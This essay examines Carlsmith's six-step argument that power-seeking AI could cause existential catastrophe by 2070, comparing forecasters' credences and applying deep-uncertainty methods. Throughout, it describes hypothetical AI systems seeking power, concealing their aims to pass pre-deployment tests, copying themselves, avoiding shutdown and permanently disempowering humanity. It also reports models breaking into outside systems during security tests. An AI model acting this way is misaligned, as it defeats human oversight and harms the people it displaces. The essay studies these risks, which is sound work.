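# Stress testing multi-step arguments for AI catastrophe with methods for deep uncertainty

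## The six-step argument and the meaning of deep uncertainty

There are no past cases from which to calculate how often artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Analysts therefore often break the outcome into steps that must all occur, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. The result is called a conjunctive estimate. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a much-discussed example. It sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 that, if all true, end in an existential catastrophe, and it puts the probability that all six are true at about 5%. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how seriously to take AI when choosing what to fund.

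He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify. A future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them might also qualify, and the argument must establish, among other things, whether it does.

### The systems and the premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. That model represents, about as well as a human could, the effects of gaining more computing power or stopping people from switching the system off. An APS system need not be superintelligent,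 and it could consist of many smaller systems working together. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional Go players, makes plans but doesn't qualify because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to advance its own objectives.

The worry is that a capable planner with the wrong objectives may have reason to acquire power at human expense, because forms of power such as money, computing capacity and freedom from interference would help with most objectives. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour misaligned when it stems from problems with a system's objectives. He contrasts misaligned power-seeking with a nuclear meltdown, because nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

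The table lists the six premises in plain words, with Carlsmith's credence in each. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The last column shows the running product of the credences from the top down.

| Premise | What it asserts | Credence, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
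| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
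| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Incentives" covers more than demand for AI agents as such. If the cheapest way to automate research happens to produce an APS system, there is an incentive to build one, just as demand for tables is an incentive to build flammable tables when nobody can make any other kind. Carlsmith's remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that people automate such work with collections of specialised tools, or with networks that do not plan in the relevant sense.

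The alignment difficulty premise compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build an unsafe one that people would still want to deploy. It can be false even if safe systems are very hard to build, provided that unsafe ones look too bad to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. He was unsure how often a system would conceal its aims well enough to pass those tests, or how often competition would push developers to deploy a system they already doubted. His 40% estimate for the premise reflects both uncertainties.

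The trillion dollars of damage in the high-impact failures premise (in 2021 dollars) is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that this premise is false, largely because he expected smaller incidents to come first and people to respond to them. He gave disempowerment 40% because he thought humanity would more likely than not keep control even after a trillion dollars of damage. He gave the last premise 95% but admits to having thought little about it. Someone who expected AI systems acting on their own values to create a good future would put it well below that.

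### From six credences to one number

Every credence in the table after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that others are true. For two claims, A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and a longer chain repeats it, with each new claim conditional on everything before it. For the six premises this gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051.

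Dropping the conditions would make the result wrong. Carlsmith puts the chance of the fourth premise, high-impact failures, at 65% given the first three, which makes the chance that all four come true 13.5%. Suppose someone estimated the chance of high-impact failures without assuming the first three premises, got about 13.5%, and used that in the multiplication instead of 65%. The doubts about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty would then count twice, and the total would be about 1% instead of 5%.

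Carlsmith's appendix contains a smaller example of the same thing. It gives a three-premise version of the argument that leaves out incentives. His credence in alignment difficulty there is 35% rather than 40%, because fewer unsafe systems would look worth deploying without strong incentives. The two figures are compatible only if his credence in alignment difficulty without strong incentives is about 15% (for illustration, 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35). The short version multiplies 65%, 35% and 20% to get 4.6%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. Its probability should be at least the long version's 5.1%, because it has weaker requirements and so covers every scenario in the long one. The gap of half a percentage point is well inside the noise he warns about, but it shows that even a careful author who tries to keep two wordings consistent can leave a small inconsistency.

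The 5% also covers only part of the risk from AI. It leaves out people using AI to seize power, and AI failures that involve no power-seeking. It also misses some catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, a laboratory might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add "a percentage point or two" for these power-seeking cases.

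He did not trust the figure much. Pessimistic and optimistic values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations were on his mind. In May 2022 he added a note to the report raising the total to above 10%, without publishing new credences for the six steps. Modest changes to several steps could produce such a doubling. For example, the total reaches 10.4% if timelines move from 65% to 75%, incentives from 80% to 92%, alignment difficulty from 40% to 46%, high-impact failures from 65% to 75% and disempowerment from 40% to 46%.

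Carlsmith's later estimates are for somewhat different events. In a shortened version of the report, which he announced in March 2023, he again wrote "greater than 10%", but for the chance that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower the human species. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not rest on the six premises, so it is a poor guide to how he would now fill in the table.

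In the 2021 report, Carlsmith also warns that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the total probability whatever its content. Using very few premises has the opposite problem, he adds, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. His shorter version of the argument was only a limited check on these problems, because he wrote it after getting used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

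### Risk with known odds and deep uncertainty

A roulette wheel presents a much easier problem. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, uses it to show what a fully laid-out decision looks like. The possible bets go down the side of a grid, the slots where the ball can land go along the top, and each cell holds the result of one bet in one case. The odds are also known. On a wheel with 37 slots, a £1 bet on a single number wins £35 one time in 37 and otherwise loses the stake, for an average loss of about 2.7 pence. The orthodox rule for such choices is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, adding these up for each action, and taking the action with the highest total. As Helgeson points out, the rule needs a single probability distribution over the possible cases and a numerical value for each outcome.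 It also assumes that someone has already drawn up the grid.

Many long-range decisions offer none of this. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, used the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts lack knowledge of at least one of these things, or where the people involved in the decision disagree about it:

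- the model that describes how the main forces in a situation interact;
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Ignorance is enough, and so is disagreement. A group can face deep uncertainty even when every member has a firm opinion.

The six-step argument is uncertain in its model, its probabilities and the values used to judge outcomes. Its author accepts that catastrophe could happen in ways the six premises don't cover, so the model is open to question. His own estimate of the overall probability ranged from 1% to 40%, and others who have worked through the premises dispute his credences. The catastrophe premise depends partly on what a person values, as does any judgement about how much present benefit to give up for a lower risk.

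Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model, while structural uncertainty is doubt about which steps the model contains and how they connect. Structural uncertainty can cause errors that wider number ranges won't fix. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the Channel Tunnel forecasts as an example. Most of the studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. Even a forecast with wide margins around every input could have been wrong, because the model left out the airlines.

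There is a serious case for keeping single probabilities. Marchau and colleagues describe a dispute over climate scenarios, in which many argue that emissions are too uncertain for anyone to derive reliable probabilities for the future climate. Their opponents reply that if experts decline to give probabilities, non-experts will supply worse ones. Carlsmith similarly thinks that a rough number for AI risk communicates more than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes it easier to find where two people disagree. That is a good reason to state credences, and the rest of this inquiry depends on his having done so. It gives less support to choosing a policy by putting 5.1% into an expected-utility calculation, when the same person would have put in 1% or 10% on another day.

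### Predicting and exploring

A model of the future can be used to predict or to explore. An analyst who wants a prediction enters the best available values and calculates an answer, which for the six-step argument is 5.1%. In exploratory modelling, the analyst runs the model over many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any run as a forecast. Lempert and colleagues wanted hundreds to millions of such runs, because a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when the guess is wrong, whereas a planner who has seen many futures can look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them. They proposed asking which present actions serve long-term interests instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. RAND's planning procedure, Robust Decision Making, developed from this change of question.

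Helgeson retells an example about Boston's water supply. Casey Brown and colleagues started with the existing reservoirs and a target of a 95% chance of meeting demand in any given year, rather than with a detailed forecast of the region's climate to design reservoirs around. They then varied temperature and rainfall in a model of the system to find the combinations at which it would miss the target. On a chart, a line separated the futures too dry for the existing system from those wet enough for it. This made the climate scientists' job much easier, since they needed to judge only which side of the line the future was likely to fall on. The method loses detail, however, because "too dry" covers both mild and severe shortfalls.

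The same treatment works on the AI argument. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 2%, a threshold invented for illustration. With Carlsmith's other five credences in place, the risk stays above 2% as long as the credence in alignment difficulty is above about 16%. If the credence in disempowerment drops from 40% to 20%, that minimum rises to about 31%. Two people who put alignment difficulty at 35% and 70% would have total risk estimates that differ by a factor of two, but they could still agree to take the precaution at either disempowerment credence. Someone who put alignment difficulty at 25% would agree with them if disempowerment were at 40%, but not if it were at 20%.

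Exploration still requires judgement. Someone has to choose the ranges, and a range that is too narrow can exclude the future that matters. The steps have to be chosen before the ranges, and running the same six premises repeatedly will never reveal a missing one. Stress testing the six-step argument therefore means asking how much its answer depends on the choice of premises, their wording and the numbers assigned to them, and which policy conclusions still hold when the probabilities are left as ranges.

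## What people estimate when asked about each premise

Carlsmith's own totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Twelve reviewers of his report also gave credences for its premises, and their totals varied more widely. The lowest, 0.00002%, came from the philosopher David Thorstad, and the highest, above 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover.

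In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They first answered alone, then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, and made final updates in May. The table gives the medians of their final forecasts. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the exercise.

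The product column multiplies the credences in each row, as an illustration. The last column holds the total that each person stated.

| Respondent | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | <0.1% | – | <0.001% |
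| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
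| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | 77% | >77% |

Instead of using the six steps, Soares gave 85% to timelines, 95% to something like alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% to catastrophe given both. Anonymous 2 gave no figure for alignment difficulty and may have misread the last premise. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave no figure for the last premise, so his product covers only five premises.

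Most people's estimates for the whole argument match the product of their estimates for each premise, with two large exceptions. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. Some of that gap may come from taking a separate median for each premise. For example, three people might judge two premises. One gives 90% and 20%, another gives 20% and 90%, and the third gives 20% to both. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median total is 18%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%.

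No such explanation is available for the gap in the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. He stated 65%, but his credences in the premises multiply to 44%. Like Soares, he suspected that arguments with many stages lead people to give lower estimates. A stated total may also include catastrophes that the six premises don't cover. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, gave 30% to the argument itself but 35% to 40% to any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

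The choice between the two numbers can affect decisions. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.5% risk, a precaution would be worth taking according to the superforecasters' direct estimate, but not according to the product of their estimates for each premise.

### Where the answers diverge

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the total at about 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave timelines only 10%, but he thought APS systems would almost certainly cause enormous damage if people built and deployed them and alignment proved difficult. Anonymous 1 gave timelines 90% and alignment difficulty 80%, but expected early warnings and corrections to prevent the damage, and so gave high-impact failures 10%. Research into whether people correct dangerous systems in time could change Anonymous 1's total a great deal but could hardly raise Wallace's, because he already gives high-impact failures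 95%.

The next table compares the lowest and highest answers for each premise. It leaves out the three incomplete rows and Thorstad, whose figures on alignment difficulty and disempowerment would dominate the comparison. That leaves eight reviewers, Carlsmith and the superforecasters.

| Premise | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest | Same ratio without the superforecasters and Anonymous 1 |
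|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25% | 90% | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Incentives | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 80% | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 10% | 90% | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 95% | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 98% | 2.5 | 2.0 |

These ratios depend on the most extreme answers, as the last column shows. The factor of 19 for disempowerment comes from the superforecasters' 5%, and the factor of 9 for high-impact failures comes from Anonymous 1's 10%. Without those two rows, estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment each vary by about a factor of five, and estimates for timelines vary more than those for high-impact failures. The sample is too small to rank the premises firmly, but it suggests that people disagree at least as much about whether humans can make AI systems safe, or recover from failures, as about when such systems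 will arrive.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in each of the first three premises and less confident in the fourth, high-impact failures. These differences nearly cancel when the four probabilities are multiplied. The resulting probability that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 is 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether that damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, to which Carlsmith gave 40% and the superforecasters 5%.

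Some of the premises are also defended on the same grounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that restates the argument, traces the leading defences of two premises to the idea that power is useful for a wide variety of goals. These premises are alignment difficulty and the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power in high-impact ways. Anyone who doubts the idea has reason to give both premises a lower probability. Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for the idea in his review, and his credence in alignment difficulty was 0.1%. Ben Garfinkel, who was also sceptical of the idea as stated, gave that premise 15%.

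### Evidence since 2021 on timelines and incentives

Developments since 2021 favour higher credences in timelines and incentives than Carlsmith's.

AI progress has often been faster than forecasters expected. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

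A later panel had similar trouble. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

Some forecasts have been roughly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median predictions for 2025 were about right on two tests and fairly close on two others. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. That error matters here because hacking is one of the abilities in Carlsmith's definition of an advanced system.

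APS systems must also plan and act, and the evaluation organisation METR measures something close to this. It estimates the longest software tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert on the panel expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured a model at just over three hours. In November METR reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours at 50% success, an easier standard.

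Agents of this kind are already commercial products, which weakens Carlsmith's main reason for doubting the incentives premise, that specialised tools might do the work instead. Competition adds to the incentive to build them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems was among the five risks with the highest expected severity.

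The timelines premise can still reasonably be considered unsettled, depending on how it is read. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Multiplying the two, as an illustration, gives about 60%, close to Carlsmith's 65% for timelines. But Carlsmith's premise is about APS systems, which need to excel only at some powerful tasks. The superforecasters of 2023 gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI by the same year. Someone who reads the premise as a claim about AGI may consider it open, while someone who applies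 Carlsmith's definition may think it is already true or nearly so.

To illustrate the second view, we can set timelines and incentives to 100% and leave everyone's other credences unchanged. Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 9.9%, Kokotajlo's product from 44% to 63%, and the superforecasters' from 0.2% to 0.3%. The ratio of Kokotajlo's product to the superforecasters' barely changes, from about 209 to about 217, because they gave nearly the same answers on these two premises. Complete agreement that APS systems are here and that companies want to deploy them would therefore not narrow this disagreement.

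The same change raises Wallace's product from 1.7% to 21%, although that product still lacks a figure for the last premise, and raises Anonymous 1's from 2.3% to 5%. Their totals were similar in 2021 but would now differ by a factor of about four, and nobody could have predicted this from the 2021 totals alone.

Holding the later credences fixed is a simplification, because researchers will have had less time to work on alignment if APS systems arrive in the 2020s than if they arrive in the 2060s. Recent events are also relevant to the later premises. During 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The harm was far below a trillion dollars, and Carlsmith had expected smaller incidents to come first. Whether these incidents make high-impact failures more or less likely depends on how people respond.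 Among the reviewers, Anonymous 1 expected warnings to lead to correction, while Soares expected society to respond badly even to clear warnings.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether people disagree this widely because they have not heard each other's reasons. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group consisted of 11 domain experts, and the sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

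The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain very well why the estimates changed so little, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

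The groups also differed little over whether advanced AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed greatly over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain hard. The concerned group reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

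Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. If a government waits until 2030 for evidence to settle this dispute, the dispute will probably still be unresolved.

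The groups also disagreed about arguments like Carlsmith's. Concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical reasoning, while sceptics doubted its value for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of danger. This may partly reflect the positions they had to defend, since people who predict a break with history have to explain how it would happen, while those who expect continuity can point to the record.

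McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, searched more widely for informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of extinction. The researchers scored each question by how much learning its answer was expected to change a forecaster's belief, as a share of the change expected from learning for certain whether extinction would occur.

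The highest-scoring question, at 6.3%, was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and people failing to respond effectively. The second, at 3.6%, was about AI systems using administrative control to take away people's assets, votes or freedom of movement. The best of ten popular questions from existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. For these superforecasters, the most useful evidence concerned damage and the human response to it, which correspond roughly to high-impact failures and disempowerment. Experts were more interested than superforecasters in whether alignment had succeeded. Most questions had only eight respondents, so these scores are suggestive at best. All the experts in the study were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so we can't tell whether the difference came from expertise, forecasting skill or prior opinion.

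### Who answers, and what counts

Surveys that ask for a single overall probability reach many more people, but they don't reveal how likely respondents think each premise is. They also ask about different events, as the selection below shows.

| Respondents | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
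| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human population below 5,000 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human population below 5,000 | 2100 | 3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment (from any cause, as worded) | 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |

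The 25% comes from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Half of them answered between 14% and 50%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is small rarely make a career of reducing it, so the group is a poor guide to expert opinion in general. It is more useful for studying disagreement among people who already take the danger seriously. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive had a correlation of only −0.25 with their estimates of risk. In a simple linear fit, the dates would account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, which again suggests that most of the disagreement comes from something other than the timelines premise.

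Selection affects the other groups too. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the selected domain experts had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy and members of that movement suggested the concerned participants for the 2023 collaboration. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among audience members at a Harvard event was in the 40% to 60% band, although they answered a slightly altered version of the question that had produced 5% among AI researchers.

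The survey of researchers was much larger, with 1,321 answers to that question, but the median doesn't show how widely they varied. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the question's framing. Phrasing can have large effects on people without special knowledge. In one test, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the wording changed.

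Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the researchers' question and got a median of 10%, with much less spread. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of cases, so the figure probably repeats what people have already written and adds little independent evidence.

It would be better to choose among human respondents by track record, but so far this hasn't helped. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, though superforecasters did worse on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

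Estimates can depend heavily on the size of the harm. In the newest panel survey, run in May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress to 2030 was slow and 5% if it was rapid. Some respondents gave the larger catastrophe a low probability because they expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Anonymous 1 doubted high-impact failures for the same reason.

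A looser threshold for catastrophe produces higher estimates, even over much shorter periods. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to things such as democracy. The experts' mean probability of such a catastrophe from AI misalignment by 2030 was about 17% with no additional precautions and 9% with practical, cost-effective ones. The 9% figure is hard to use in judging a policy because the question didn't specify the precautions, and experts may have imagined different ones. Neither figure can be used as an estimate for Carlsmith's high-impact failures premise, because that premise's financial threshold is ten times higher.

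Across all the questions in the expert panel's early surveys, Murphy and colleagues attributed roughly half the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would resolve the disagreement but leave that expert's own uncertainty.

### Values in the last premise

Forecasting skill helps little with the catastrophe premise, which depends on what makes a future good. Carlsmith gave the premise 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%. He chose not to defer to them partly because the question is an ethical one. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because AI systems that escaped control might have values only slightly different from human values, or even better ones. The philosopher Christian Tarsney thought it plausible that humans in such a future ought to have handed over power but hadn't.

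Respondents to the February 2026 survey had the same difficulty, though nobody asked them about this premise separately. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Each respondent's single percentage therefore combines a prediction with that person's own idea of what would be lost.

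The 2023 collaboration avoided much of this problem with a narrow definition that counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with world output under $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. A comfortable but powerless humanity would not qualify. On a question about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

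Carlsmith's six steps can be separated in a similar way. The product of all six of his estimates is about 25 times the superforecasters'. If the multiplication stops at disempowerment, leaving out the last premise, his figure is 5.4% and theirs is 0.5%, a ratio of about 10. A policymaker who regards permanent loss of human control as unacceptable, whatever AI systems would do with the future, can use those figures.

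## How uncertainty about premises changes the product

When several probabilities are multiplied, changing any one of them by a given percentage changes the product by the same percentage. If Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty rises by a quarter, to 50%, the product also rises by a quarter, from 5.1% to 6.4%. Raising his 80% for incentives by a quarter, to 100%, has the same effect. Economists would say the product has an elasticity of one with respect to each premise.

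People usually argue in percentage points, however, and ten points is a larger share of a low credence than of a high one. If P is the total and p is the credence in one premise, then

change in P = (P ÷ p) × change in p

so a ten-point change matters most where p is smallest. The table applies this to Carlsmith's credences as an illustration.

| Premise changed | Carlsmith's credence | Total if ten points lower | Total if ten points higher |
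|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Catastrophe (capped at 100%) | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All six | – | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Ten points is small compared with the differences between Carlsmith's reviewers, but raising every premise by that much gives a total almost eight times as high as lowering every premise by the same amount. Shifts of about ten points would roughly account for the changes in Carlsmith's own central estimate.

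Changing one premise can also lower the total by a larger factor than it can raise it, because no credence can exceed 100%. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to 100% would multiply his total by 2.5, to 12.8%. Lowering it to Thorstad's 0.1% would divide his total by 400, to about 0.013%.

### Doubts that rise and fall together

Carlsmith's credences are conditional, so multiplying them already accounts for dependence between the premises. But a person can also be unsure what the credences should be, and doubts about different credences may have a common source.

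Suppose each of six premises could have a probability of 20% or 80%, with both values equally likely, so the average for each is 50%. If the six probabilities vary independently, their average product is 50% to the sixth power, or 1.6%. If they rise and fall together, the product is either 0.0064% (when all six are 20%) or 26.2% (when all six are 80%). The average of those two products is 13.1%, more than eight times the average in the independent case.

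The general rule for two uncertain probabilities, p and q, is

average of (p × q) = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q

where the covariance measures how far the two move together. For two of the premises above, the average product is 25% if they are independent and 34% if they move together. Partial links among the six have intermediate effects. If only two premises move together, the average product is 2.1%, and if the six form two separate groups of three, it is 6.8%.

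Links like these are plausible in the six-step argument. For example, someone who has underrated how useful power is to an AI system has probably set the probabilities of both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures too low. High-impact failures and disempowerment both depend on how well people respond to warnings.

Carefully conditioning each premise on the earlier ones accounts for uncertainty that the premises share. Suppose someone is 50% confident that all six premises deserve a credence of 80% and 50% confident that they all deserve 20%. Their credence in the first premise should be 50%. The first premise coming true would be evidence for the 80% view, so their credence in the second, given the first, should be 68%. The remaining conditional credences should be about 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, and the six multiply to 13.1%. Someone who instead assigns 50% to every premise, because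 each looks like a toss-up when considered alone, gets 1.6%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named a family of mistakes that make conjunctive estimates too low the "multiple stage fallacy". His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage and a 2% chance of winning the nomination.

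When Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably imagined the later stages with the Trump of 2015 in mind, instead of a candidate who had already won a string of primaries. Similarly, in the example with six linked premises, the chance of the last two is 64% after the other four have come true.

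The case is persuasive mainly because of the market odds along the way. Trump's eventual win is weaker evidence, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

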